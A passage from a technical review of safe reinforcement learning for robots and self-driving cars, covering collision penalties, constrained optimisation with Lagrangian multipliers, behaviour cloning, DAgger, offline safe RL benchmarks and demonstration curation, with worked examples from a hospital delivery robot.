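Knox and colleagues converted the indifference points of the nine rewards into kilometres driven per collision and compared them with estimates for drivers in the United States. Even the strictest reward would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

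The comparison is rough. Knox and colleagues estimated the drunk teenager's crash rate by multiplying the ordinary teenage rate by 37. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. The calculation also leaves out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. These problems are small compared with a factor of 2,000, but the rewards were for research in simulators, and nobody had proposed putting the controllers on the road.

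The audit also covered the obvious argument for small penalties, that a large one can teach the car to stay parked. To avoid this, it suggested starting training from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its full value as the driving improves. For the delivery robot, the penalty would start below 80 and end above 900. The full penalty still defines the task, and the smaller ones are only temporary shaping.

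The nine rewards date from 2017 to 2020. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It cites 72 papers for collision penalties and 38 for penalties on drifting from the lane centre, which the audit classed as shaping. It also cites 11 papers that end an episode when the car stands still for too long, which suggests that designers do run into the parking problem. The review records which terms the rewards contain but not how large they are, so it doesn't show whether newer rewards would pass the audit's tests.

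### Setting a limit instead of a price

A hospital manager is more likely to say that the robot may collide on at most 0.5% of its trips than to name a price for a collision. A constrained Markov decision process allows engineers to write the requirement in that form. It adds to the ordinary decision process a cost function c, which is separate from the reward, and a limit d. The task is then to maximize the expected return subject to

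J_c(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where J_c(π) is the expected total cost under policy π. For the robot, let c be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and let γ be 1. J_c is then simply the probability of a collision, and the manager's limit is d = 0.005.

The short route breaks this limit, and the long route stays further below it than necessary. The best policy is to choose between them at random. If the robot takes the short route on a fraction m of its trips, its expected return is 80 + 9m and its collision rate is 0.01m. At m = ½, its collision rate is exactly 0.5% and its expected return is 84.5.

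No fixed penalty makes this policy the only optimal one. With a penalty of P for each collision, the mixture earns 80 + m(9 − 0.01P). If P is below 900, the return rises with m, so the robot should always take the short route, and if P is above 900, it should never take it. At exactly 900 every mixture earns 80, so the half-and-half policy earns no more than one that collides twice as often.

The Lagrangian method replaces the fixed penalty with a number λ, called a multiplier, that the algorithm adjusts during training. It repeats two steps:

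1. Update the policy to increase J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), where J is the expected return.
2. Replace λ with λ + η(J_c(π) − d), or with 0 if the result is negative.

The step size η sets how fast the multiplier λ changes. The multiplier rises while the controller exceeds the limit and falls while it is below the limit, so the engineer specifies the limit and the algorithm searches for the penalty size.

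Suppose the delivery robot trains this way with η = 16,000, and it always settles on the better route before λ changes. At first λ is 0 and the robot takes the short route. Its collision rate is 0.005 over the limit, so λ rises by 80 each round. After 12 rounds λ is 960, and the robot switches to the long route. Its collision rate is now 0.005 under the limit, so λ drops to 880 and the robot switches back. From then on it alternates between the two routes.

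Averaged over the later rounds, the robot takes the short route half the time, which is the right proportion. But it never follows a half-and-half policy in any single round, so an engineer who stops training gets a controller that either breaks the limit or is more cautious than necessary. Real controllers change more gradually but have the same problem. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) attributes such swings to the multiplier responding only after violations have happened.

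The method only partly solves the beginner's problem. With λ = 0, a beginner that crashes on half of its trips has no reason to park. But its crash rate exceeds the limit by 0.495, so after one round λ jumps to 7,920 and parking becomes the better choice. While the robot stands still, λ falls by 80 per round, so λ takes 98 rounds to return to 80. A smaller step size would shorten the overreaction, but the robot would keep crashing for longer before λ had any effect.

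### How much of the case against fixed penalties applies to control

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that when a requirement is not negotiable, engineers should solve the constrained problem instead of adding a penalty with a fixed weight. They write about deep learning in general, and their experiments do not involve controllers.

One of their arguments is that the right penalty may not exist. Their example is to choose x between 0 and π/2 so that cos(x) is as small as possible while sin(x) stays at or below a limit, here 0.5. As x grows, the cosine falls and the sine rises, so the solution is x = π/6, where the sine is exactly 0.5 and the cosine is 0.87. The penalized version of the problem is to minimize

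cos(x) + c × sin(x)

for some fixed weight c. The graph of this sum is an arch, so its lowest point is always at one of the ends. With c below 1 it is x = π/2, where the sine is 1, twice the limit. With c above 1 it is x = 0, where the sine is 0 and the cosine has its worst value, 1. No choice of c gives π/6.

The delivery robot also jumps from one extreme to the other as the penalty grows. However, its half-and-half policy ties for best at P = 900, whereas π/6 never minimizes the penalized sum. The difference arises because the robot can act at random. If the cosine problem also allowed a coin toss between x = 0 and x = π/2, the average sine and cosine would both be 0.5, which meets the limit on average and is much better than the cosine of 0.87 at π/6. In reinforcement learning, a controller can always mix two behaviours in this way. Its expected return and expected cost are then the corresponding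 averages, so mixing can reach points on the straight line between the two behaviours that no single behaviour can reach.

Santiago Paternain and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2019. They assumed that policies may choose actions with any probabilities and that at least one policy stays strictly within the limits. The constrained problem and its Lagrangian version then have the same best value, a property called a zero duality gap. For some fixed multiplier, the solution of the constrained problem is therefore also one of the best policies for the penalized problem. For the robot, that multiplier is 900.

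In reinforcement learning, unlike in the cosine example, a suitable penalty therefore does exist. But at that penalty the right policy can score the same as policies that break the limit, as happens with the robot. The theorem also covers all possible policies, while a neural network can represent only some of them and training may not find the best one. Engineers also often remove the randomness after training by having the controller always take its most probable action, which would make the half-and-half robot take the same route every time.

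A penalty can make the right mixture the only optimum if it applies only to the excess over the limit. Suppose the robot loses K × (collision rate − 0.005) when its collision rate is above 0.5%, and nothing otherwise. Its return rises with m up to m = ½, then falls if K is above 900. Any K above 900 therefore gives the half-and-half policy, so the engineer does not have to find an exact value. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism.

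Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the corresponding condition for their algorithm, which requires a penalty factor at least as large as the multiplier at the optimum and a policy that meets the limits with room to spare. They criticize earlier penalties of this type because the penalty is zero until the controller breaks the limit, and the sudden change makes training unstable. Their version adds a capped reward for staying below the limit. Without the cap, the reward for staying far below the limit could produce a controller that never attempts the task. They also derive a bound on the error from their approximations.

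A penalty on the excess cannot be part of the reward for a single step, as an ordinary penalty can, because one collision does not show whether the robot's collision rate is over 0.5%. The algorithm has to estimate the rate from many trips. Estimating a rate near 0.5% to within about 0.1 percentage points takes around 5,000 trips, and the rate changes whenever the policy does. The Lagrangian method needs the same estimate to set its multiplier.

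Ramirez and colleagues also argue that penalties are slow to tune, and their argument applies largely unchanged to control. A penalty sets a trade-off, and the engineer learns the resulting violation rate only after a full training run. In one example, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to equal zero, and finding a suitable penalty took seven runs. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or lower, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a Lagrangian multiplier, 15 reached the target. Those runs had an accuracy of 84%, compared with 74% for the nearest penalty weight that met the requirement.

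They concede that a finer search would probably have found a penalty that worked. In control problems the search is harder than in these examples, because the right penalty depends on the environment. The robot's threshold rose from 900 to 9,900 when the risk on the short route fell from 1% to 0.1%, while the manager's limit stayed at 0.5%.

Their remaining argument is about accountability. Lowering the robot's penalty from 1,000 to 800 looks like routine tuning, but it sends the robot back to the short route. Raising the limit from 0.5% to 1% has the same effect, but anyone who reads the specification can see what has changed. This argument does not depend on the mathematics, so it applies to a robot as much as to a classifier. It may be the most important one for safety, because a regulator can check a collision rate but not whether 800 was a reasonable penalty.

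Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their own position. Penalties suit things that people merely want less of, such as jerky movement, and in many applications a little tuning gives an acceptable result. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge. The plain Lagrangian method fails even on their cosine example unless the multiplier is given extra damping, which adds another setting to tune. A controller that meets a limit during training may also not meet it in new situations. They reply, correctly, that penalties have the same problem, so neither method guarantees how the robot will behave in a different building.

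### How large is large enough

The strongest defence of fixed penalties tries to calculate the size instead of searching for it. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, point out that a separate cost function can be as hard to design as a reward, and ask how large a penalty must be for the best policy to be safe whatever the rest of the reward looks like. They call a policy safe if no other policy has a lower probability of reaching an unsafe state. Their answer, the Minmax penalty, is

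min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/C}

R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest rewards for a single step. D is the largest expected number of steps that any policy takes to finish from any state. C measures how much the controller's choices matter, based on the smallest difference in the probability of ending safely between one policy and another. If the reward for entering an unsafe state is below the number calculated from these four quantities, the best policy is safe.

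Suppose the delivery robot can only choose between the two routes. The smallest reward for a step is −1, and the largest is 99, for the step that reaches the door. The longer route takes 20 steps, and the routes differ by 0.01 in the probability of arriving safely. The formula gives −100 × 20/0.01 = −200,000. A penalty of just over 900 would be enough for this robot, but the formula has to work for every reward within the same range. As C approaches 0, the required penalty grows without limit. If C is 0, the controller's choices have no effect on safety and no penalty helps.

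The result holds under several conditions:

- Future rewards are not discounted.
- Every unsafe state ends the episode.
- The controller's choices affect the probability of ending safely.
- A controller that never finishes keeps losing reward without limit.

The delivery robot breaks the last condition if parking carries no penalty, so the engineer would have to penalise it for standing still. The condition on discounting also matters, since most algorithms discount future rewards. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 200,000 for a crash 100 steps ahead is discounted to about 5.

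Nangue Tasse and colleagues' definition of safety may not suit every application. If every route carries some risk, the safe policy takes the least risky one, however long it is. This may be right for a nuclear plant but not for parcel delivery. They acknowledge that their method produces very cautious behaviour and treats all unsafe states alike, so that breaking a vase counts as much as injuring a child.

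Calculating C and D exactly would require knowing the outcomes of every policy. The practical algorithm therefore estimates the penalty during training, as the difference between the lowest and highest state values the controller has learned so far. This amounts to setting C to 1, which is reasonable only when chance has little effect on outcomes. Otherwise the penalty starts too small and grows as accidents lower the value estimates. The proof covers only the exact formula, so the evidence for the algorithm comes from experiments.

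In a small grid with a patch of lava, where one move in four was random, Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared fixed penalties from 0 to 5 with a learned penalty. Small penalties left the controller unsafe and large ones slowed training, while the learned penalty balanced safety and training speed well. In a second test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among obstacles. Two constrained methods with a limit of zero had a relatively high failure rate, while the learned penalty led to a much lower one, with somewhat lower returns. The researchers had modified this task so that any collision ended the episode, which is the case the theory covers. The results are therefore weak evidence about tasks where a robot can break a limit and continue, such as by driving too fast.

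### Why a limit on the average still allows violations

A robot that takes the short route half the time meets its 0.5% limit but still collides about once every 200 trips. Because the limit applies only to the average, it allows a 1% risk, twice the limit, on every short-route trip.

A smaller limit on expected cost gives more protection. If every violation has a cost of at least 1 and there is no discounting, the probability of at least one violation in an episode cannot exceed the expected cost. A limit of 0.005 therefore guarantees that at most 0.5% of trips include a collision. A limit of 25 gives no such guarantee, because every episode could include violations. Discounting also weakens the protection. With γ = 0.99, a collision 100 steps into the trip counts as only 0.37, so a limit of 0.01 would allow collisions at that point on up to 2.7% of trips.

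A cost limit of 25 is nevertheless the usual setting in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. Belouadah and colleagues used it on nine tasks in which simulated robots had to avoid hazards or stay below a speed. Their method adds a correction to a Lagrangian method, which switches on as soon as the controller exceeds the limit. The correction is weaker where a change in the policy has a larger effect on the cost, because it could overshoot there. On all nine tasks the average cost at the end of training was below the limit, between 4.8 and 24.5.

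Several established methods exceeded the limit, including four with average costs between 32.7 and 34.8 on a task where a simulated car has to press buttons. Belouadah and colleagues' method did well by the benchmark's standard, but an average cost of 24 allows many violations. The controllers also exceeded the limit during training. In the three tasks for which the paper reports recovery times by type of situation, the method took an average of between 2.3 and 7.5 rounds of training to get back below the limit.

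Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that no number of catastrophic failures is acceptable, so they reject positive limits on expected cost and set the limit to zero. Costs are never negative, so an expected cost of exactly zero means that violations have probability zero. The limit on average cost is therefore equivalent to the strict requirement only when the limit is zero. Safety then depends on how close training gets to zero.

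The Lagrangian method works poorly with a limit of zero. The multiplier falls only when the cost is below the limit, and the cost cannot be negative, so the multiplier can never fall. Every accident during training, including those from random exploration, makes the controller permanently more cautious. If the multiplier starts too low, the controller stays unsafe for a long time, and if it starts too high, the controller may never learn the task.

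At each update, Wagner and colleagues' own algorithm calculates the largest cost reduction that a small change to the policy could achieve. Instead of using a multiplier, it requires a fixed fraction of that reduction (75% in their main experiments) and uses the remaining freedom to increase the reward. They prove that, when the numbers of states and actions are finite, an idealized version converges to the lowest possible cost and to the best reward at that cost. The practical version relies on estimates. They tested it on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, with 20 million steps of training and five runs per task.

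On three of the tasks, 98% to 100% of episodes had no violations. On the other four, which involve pushing an object or reaching goals among many hazards, 66% to 79% had none. The table gives results for one of these four, in which a simulated car has to reach goals. It compares the paper's method with four others that also had a limit of zero. The last column counts the return as 0 for any episode with a violation.

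| Method | How it handles the limit | Episodes without a violation | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adds a multiplier to PPO, a standard training algorithm | 45% | 1.2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Adds a multiplier to TRPO, which keeps each policy change small | 75% | 0.23 |
| CPO | Tries to stay within the limit at every update | 82% | −0.73 |
| C-TRPO | Reshapes the range of allowed updates to contain only safe policies | 89% | −1.9 |
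| SB-TRPO | Requires a fraction of the possible cost reduction at each update | 66% | 1.4 |

The safest method in the table, C-TRPO, had violations in about one episode in nine and performed the task worst. SB-TRPO earned the most reward and had violations in about one episode in three. The engineer still has to trade safety against performance, although the problem as stated doesn't allow it. When Wagner and colleagues loosened the limit to 15 for the other methods, those methods became clearly less safe on the easier tasks without earning substantially more. On the harder tasks they earned modestly more but also became clearly less safe.

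Wagner and colleagues suspect that part of the remaining gap comes from problems all the methods share: violations are rare, and algorithms estimate their effects from limited samples. They recommend combining their method with safeguards that act while the controller is in use.

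## Choosing the data a controller learns from

With a penalty or a cost limit, a controller still has to discover by trial and error how to avoid bad outcomes. Demonstrations can spare it much of this. A hospital porter could steer the delivery robot along the long route a few hundred times. An algorithm then trains a policy to choose the porter's action in each recorded state, which engineers call behaviour cloning. It minimizes the average error

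L(π) = (1/N) × Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ)

over the N recorded pairs, where ℓ measures how far the policy's choice in state sᵢ is from the recorded action aᵢ. The formula contains no reward, so nobody has to put a price on a collision. What the robot learns then depends on the recordings, and engineers can change those in several ways.

### What engineers do to the data

The simplest step is to select good demonstrations. If one of five porters steers jerkily, the engineer can drop that porter's trips. The engineer can also remove unsafe trips with a rule, such as discarding every recording in which the robot came within half a metre of a person.

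Some situations are too rare to influence training much. Suppose a wheelchair comes out of a lift in 20 of 10,000 recorded trips. If the trips are equally long, these 20 make up 0.2% of the training examples, so a policy can handle wheelchairs badly and still have a low average error. Multiplying the errors on those trips by 10 raises their share of the total weight to about 2%, but the data still contain only 20 trips with a wheelchair.

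Engineers can also create data. They might take a recorded trip, shift the robot's recorded position half a metre to the side at one point, and calculate a smooth path back to the route. The result is an example of recovering from a mistake the porter never made.

The last option is to keep all the data, such as the whole log of an older controller, and label each step with a cost, for example 1 whenever the robot is too close to a person. An engineer can then use an algorithm that takes the costs into account.

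### What good data achieves

Removing unsafe recordings can make a controller much safer. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published DSRL, a collection of more than 75,000 recorded runs from 38 simulated tasks in robot control, navigation and driving, with a cost label on every step. For each task they trained one clone on all the runs and another only on the runs that met the cost limit. On a scale where 1 is the limit, filtering lowered the average cost from 2.30 to 0.60 over 15 tasks from Safety Gymnasium, and from 3.35 to 0.84 over five tasks with simulated cars, drones and walking robots. The filtered clones earned somewhat less reward.

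Concentrating on difficult examples helps too. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) used more than 100,000 miles of San Francisco driving, recorded by the self-driving company Waymo and cut into 10-second segments. They trained a classifier to predict whether Waymo's planning software would collide or nearly collide in each segment, ranked the segments by this prediction, and tested clones in simulation on the hardest 1%. A clone trained on 6.4 million unselected segments collided or left the road in 9.74% of these tests, compared with 5.79% for a clone trained on 400,000 segments taken only from the hardest 10%.

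Demonstrations also contain information that is hard to express as a reward. Lu and colleagues compared the clone with a controller trained on the same unselected segments using only a simple safety reward. Across all tests, the clone failed less often (4.35% against 6.66%) and covered 99% of the human driver's distance, against 78%. The reward-trained car also swerved more and accelerated more abruptly.

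### How small errors compound

Cloning measures a policy's error in the states the expert visited, but in use, the policy's own actions determine which states come next. If the delivery robot drifts 20 centimetres further left than any porter did, it has no example to copy. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong, and a wrong action can take it further from the recorded path.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 how bad this can get. Suppose that a task has T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the clone picks a different action from the expert with probability ε in the states the expert visits. Let J(π) be the clone's expected total cost and J(π*) the expert's. Then

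J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

T is squared because the clone can first leave the expert's path on any of T steps, with a probability of at most ε on each, and can then incur the maximum loss on up to T steps.

On a trip of 100 steps, a clone that is wrong once in 1,000 choices (ε = 0.001) can incur an extra cost of up to 0.001 × 100² = 10, out of a maximum of 100. If the robot never recovers after its first wrong action and incurs a cost of 1 on every step from then on, its expected cost is about 4.9, roughly half the bound. Doubling the length of the trip quadruples the bound.

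These are worst cases. A robot that drifts but returns to a familiar state does much better, and many cloned controllers have worked well in practice. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

### Letting the learner make the mistakes

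Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects examples in the states that the learner itself reaches. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the algorithm trains a policy on the recording.
2. The policy performs the task and makes its own mistakes.
3. The expert labels each state that the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
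4. The algorithm adds these labels to the data, trains a new policy on all of it, and returns to step 2.

If a policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states that the policy itself visits, its extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 0.1 instead of 10. This bound is also a worst case, but it grows in proportion to T instead of T².

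The hundredfold difference slightly overstates DAgger's advantage. DAgger's full guarantee adds a constant that does not grow with T, and it requires a number of training rounds that grows roughly in proportion to T. The two values of ε also measure error on different states. DAgger's ε may be larger, because matching the expert in a wide variety of awkward states may be harder than matching it on a few tidy routes.

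The size of u matters most for safety. If the robot bumps a wheel against the kerb and the expert can straighten it within a step or two, u is small. If one wrong action sends the robot down a staircase, even the expert can't recover, so u can be as large as T and the bound is 10 again. DAgger therefore protects much better against gradual drift than against a single irreversible mistake.

Ross and colleagues used a person's demonstrations to train a simple controller to steer a kart in a racing game, on a track that floats in space. More laps from the same person did not make the cloned kart fall off less often, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap each, the kart never fell off. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the clone had no examples of what to do right in front of one, and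 it often got stuck there. Controllers trained with DAgger learned to get free.

DAgger requires a half-trained controller to act and make mistakes, which is harmless in a video game. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) point out in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that it may be impossible to put a human driver in the dangerous situations a half-trained policy would reach. An expert can label such states in a simulator or from recordings, but someone still has to produce them.

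### Why removing near-accidents can make a controller less safe

Suppose the hospital has recorded 1,000 trips. The robot came within half a metre of a wall on 30 of them, and the porter steered it back. An engineer who discards every trip with a violation deletes these 30, and with them the only recordings that show how to get away from a wall. The remaining trips are easier to copy, so the clone's measured error may even fall, but the clone will have no example to follow if the robot drifts towards a wall.

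The kart and Mario experiments show the effect of missing recoveries directly. The evidence from filtered data is more mixed. Filtering lowered the cost on most of the tasks Liu and colleagues reported, but on one of the three driving tasks the cost rose from 1.8 to 3.25 times the limit. Missing recoveries or the smaller number of runs left for training could explain this increase.

An engineer can reduce the conflict by filtering parts of trips instead of whole trips. The clone then learns from the porter steering away from the wall but not from the robot approaching it. This takes more work, since someone has to decide where each recovery begins. A plain clone would copy any failures in its data, but other training algorithms can make use of failures that are labeled as such. Lu and colleagues mention a drone project in which researchers collected many kinds of crashes and trained on them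 together with examples of safe flight.

The remaining option is to synthesize the missing examples of recovery. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) did this for a car at Waymo after plain imitation was not enough. Its network received a simplified top-down picture of the road, the traffic lights and other road users, and produced a path for the next two seconds. When trained only to imitate about 60 days of continuous expert driving, it handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lanes, but it could get stuck behind a parked car or hit it.

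Bansal and colleagues altered recorded paths so that the network could learn how to return to the lane. They kept the start and end of each path fixed, moved the midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve through the new point. They gave each altered example a tenth of the weight of a real one so that the network would not learn to swerve.

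Some of the altered paths ran into other cars or off the road. Bansal and colleagues kept these paths and added training penalties for overlapping with another object or leaving the road. The recorded driving contained no collisions, so without the altered paths a collision penalty would have had little effect after early training. In the final version they also switched off imitation for a random half of the examples, leaving only the penalties and other supporting terms.

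Each version was tested in simulation on 20 variations of each situation. When the car started off-centre and at an angle on the approach to a curve, the plain clone never recovered. A version with altered paths but no new penalties recovered in the half of the cases where the car was moving more slowly, and the final version recovered in all of them. When a car was parked on the right, the altered paths alone did not help, and every version except the final one hit the parked car about half the time. The final version hit it in 10% of cases, some of which left too little time to steer round it. When approaching a slow car at speed, the final version did worse than one of the others, because in two extreme cases it tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road.

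The final model also drove a real car, although Bansal and colleagues said it was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning. The percentages are rough because there were only 20 cases per situation, but the comparison shows that synthetic data alone solved only part of the problem and that the penalties had nothing to act on without it.

### Copying the wrong cue

Good demonstrations can teach the wrong lesson even when they cover every kind of situation. De Haan and colleagues give the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. If the camera image includes the dashboard, a clone can predict the driver's braking almost perfectly by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the car has braked, so the clone doesn't brake for a pedestrian. De Haan and colleagues call this problem causal confusion. A clone that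 cannot see the dashboard has to rely on the pedestrian instead.

The car is an illustration, but they tested the same idea on five standard control tasks and games. In one condition, the learner could see the expert's previous action, for example as a small number in the corner of a game screen. Clones with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never caught up, even though the information should have been harmless. All the clones had almost no error on expert recordings kept aside for testing. In Pong, the clone with the extra information had lower error on those recordings but played worse.

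De Haan and colleagues also reproduce driving-simulator results from Dequan Wang and colleagues. A clone that could see its car's recent path predicted the expert's driving better than one that could not, but it averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the other. The spread between runs was wide (5.72 and 2.55), so the difference in collisions is suggestive but not conclusive. Bansal and colleagues had anticipated the same problem. They worried that a clone might learn to stop at a stop sign only if its recent path showed it already slowing down, in which case it would never stop. They therefore hid the recent path in half of the training examples.

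Comparing a cloned controller's choices with the expert's on new recordings can rank controllers in the wrong order. Bansal and colleagues' plain clone stayed closer to the expert's path on 10,000 recorded examples than their final model did, although the final model drove much better. Anyone certifying a cloned controller therefore has to test it by letting it drive, at least in simulation.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy also requires the controller to act. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs switched off, then run it with different subsets to find the one that earns the highest return. On two simple tasks this closed most of the gap after tens of episodes, but they had not yet tried it on realistic driving. Researchers are still searching for remedies. *GABRIL* (2025) uses data on where people look to guide the clone towards the relevant parts of the scene.

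### Rare scenes, where examples run out

Waymo's clone improved when trained on the hardest tenth of the segments, but not when trained on only the hardest 1%. With just those 40,000 segments, it failed more often than with the hardest tenth. Lu and colleagues therefore added a reward to guide the car in situations where examples are scarce. Their controller learns both by imitating human drivers and by trial and error in simulation. The reward is zero unless the car comes within a metre of another object or the road edge, and becomes more negative the closer it gets. It can be this simple because the demonstrations teach everything else about driving.

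The table shows the percentage of the hardest 1% of test segments in which each controller collided or left the road.

| Training segments | Cloning | Imitation in a simulator | Reward only | Imitation plus reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.74 | 7.28 | 5.29 | 3.72 |
| Hardest 10% | 5.79 | 4.21 | 4.33 | 2.59 |
| Hardest 1% | 7.66 | 4.24 | 4.15 | 3.61 |

Lu and colleagues report that their combined method reduced failures by more than 38%. That figure matches the comparison with imitation in a simulator, where the clone is exposed to the results of its own actions. Compared with plain cloning on the same data, the reduction is 55%. The gain is concentrated in the difficult segments. Over all test segments, the combined method failed in 2.81% of cases and imitation in a simulator in 2.45%, a difference within the variation between runs.

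The combined method also drove more hesitantly. After training on the hardest tenth, it covered 88% of the human driver's distance, while the clone covered 98%. A small extra reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a major loss of safety.

The other road users in the simulator repeated their recorded movements and did not react to the car, which could affect the result either way. When Lu and colleagues sorted a sample of failures by cause, 15 of the 40 for the combined method were collisions in which another vehicle hit the car after it had left the recorded path. A real driver might have braked. However, the simulator also cannot show whether the car's unusual behaviour would cause accidents around it.

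### Learning from a log with cost labels

Offline safe reinforcement learning goes further than cloning the safe part of a log. It tries to solve a constrained Markov decision process using only the logged rewards and costs, and in principle it can combine the good parts of different runs.

An algorithm that learns from a fixed log can underestimate the risk of actions that appear rarely in it. Suppose the hospital's log contains 1,000 trips on the long route and five on the short one. If the true collision risk on the short route is 1% per trip, there is a 95% chance that none of the five trips includes a collision. In that case the algorithm estimates the risk as zero, and it always chooses the short route because that route earns more reward. In ordinary training, the robot would eventually collide and the algorithm would correct its estimate. With a fixed log, it gets no new data to correct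 the error, and it favours the actions whose risk it has underestimated.

Liu and colleagues compared several algorithms with plain and filtered cloning. The table gives results for four of them on the 23 representative tasks they report. In each group of tasks, a reward of 0 corresponds to the lowest recorded return and 1 to the highest.

| Method | How it uses the log | Tasks within the cost limit | Reward: Safety Gymnasium | Reward: BulletSafetyGym | Reward: driving |
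|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | Copies every run | 6 of 23 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| BC-Safe | Copies only the runs within the limit | 19 of 23 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| CDT | Predicts the next action for a requested reward and cost | 13 of 23 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| CPQ | Estimates the future reward and cost of each action | 11 of 23 | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.06 |

Copying the safe runs, the simplest use of the cost labels, met the limit most often. CDT earned more reward but exceeded the limit on ten tasks. CPQ's cost ranged from 12.5 times the limit on one task, in which a car has to press buttons, to almost zero on the driving tasks, where it earned less reward than the worst recorded run. Liu and colleagues attribute such swings to errors in estimating cost. The controller takes too many risks if the estimate is too low and barely attempts the task if it is too high.

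These algorithms also depend on correct labels. Liu and colleagues relabelled some high-cost runs as low-cost and raised their recorded reward. Several algorithms then performed much worse, and on the Safety Gymnasium tasks CPQ earned far less reward at a higher cost. A plant log would contain the same kind of error if operators failed to record some alarms. For most algorithms, the cost fell as the number of runs increased.

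A controller can stay within the limit and still commit many violations, as in the Safety Gymnasium tests with a limit of 25. According to *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), DSRL evaluations use cost limits of 20, 40 and 80 per episode for Safety Gymnasium and of 10, 20 and 40 for the other two groups. Researchers still use the collection, and *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports experiments on the same 38 tasks. Safe reinforcement learning algorithms generated all of the data in simulators, so the tests provide little evidence about logs that people produced.

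### Scoring demonstrations by their effect

Filters and weights rely on somebody's opinion of which examples are good. Newer methods for robots try to measure how each demonstration affects the trained policy. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy on all the demonstrations, runs it 25 to 100 times, and marks each run +1 for success or −1 for failure. It then estimates how strongly each demonstration encouraged the actions in each run, multiplies each estimate by that run's mark, and averages the results to score the demonstration. It discards the demonstrations with the lowest scores and trains again.

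Suppose a demonstration encouraged the actions in two successful runs with strengths 0.2 and 0.1, and those in a failed run with strength 0.6. Its score is (0.2 + 0.1 − 0.6)/3 = −0.1, so it is a candidate for removal. In principle, a demonstration's influence is the change that would result from retraining without it. Retraining hundreds of times would take too long, so Agia and colleagues approximate this influence from how each example affects the network's parameters.

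In one experiment, a robot arm had to push a recycling bin under a shelf. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and the rest picked it up first. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which the robot could not see, so that sliding no longer worked. The original policy still slid the bin every time and always failed. After the algorithm linked these failures to the sliding demonstrations and removed many of those demonstrations, the retrained policy succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs. DemInf, a rival method that scores the quality of demonstrations without running the policy, rated the less uniform pick-up demonstrations as worse, and the resulting policy kept sliding.

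Another test shows that scoring can reduce causal confusion. The arm had to pull a book off a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each motion occurred more often with one background colour. The original policy often followed the colour and made the upper book fall by pulling horizontally. It succeeded in 44% of runs, compared with 84% after Agia and colleagues curated the data.

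These gains depend on the task. On one simulated task, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance, while on another, removing almost any of them made the policy worse. The method can also correct only for failures that occur in test runs. The arm stopped sliding the bin because the researchers had run it with the altered bin, and a change they had not tried would not have affected the scores.

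CUPID and Demo-SCORE measure task success, not safety. Demo-SCORE trains classifiers to tell successful runs from failed ones, and DemInf measures only how varied and predictable the demonstrations are. CUPID would give a high score to a porter who always delivers the parcel but drives close to patients. Its formula works with any return, so an engineer could give every run with a violation a return of −1. But if the robot has a violation on 1% of its trips, there is a 78% chance that 25 runs contain none. In that case the scores would carry no information about violations, and the engineer would have to keep running the controller until some occurred.

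## Hand-written rules that block or replace actions

An engineer can use an action filter to forbid dangerous actions before training starts, rather than waiting for violations to occur. It is hard to decide which actions to block, because an action can be harmless in itself and still make an accident unavoidable a few seconds later.

### Why a rule has to look ahead

Suppose a car is driving at v = 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes can slow it by b = 5 m/s². To stop, it needs

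v² / (2b) = 100 / 10 = 10 metres

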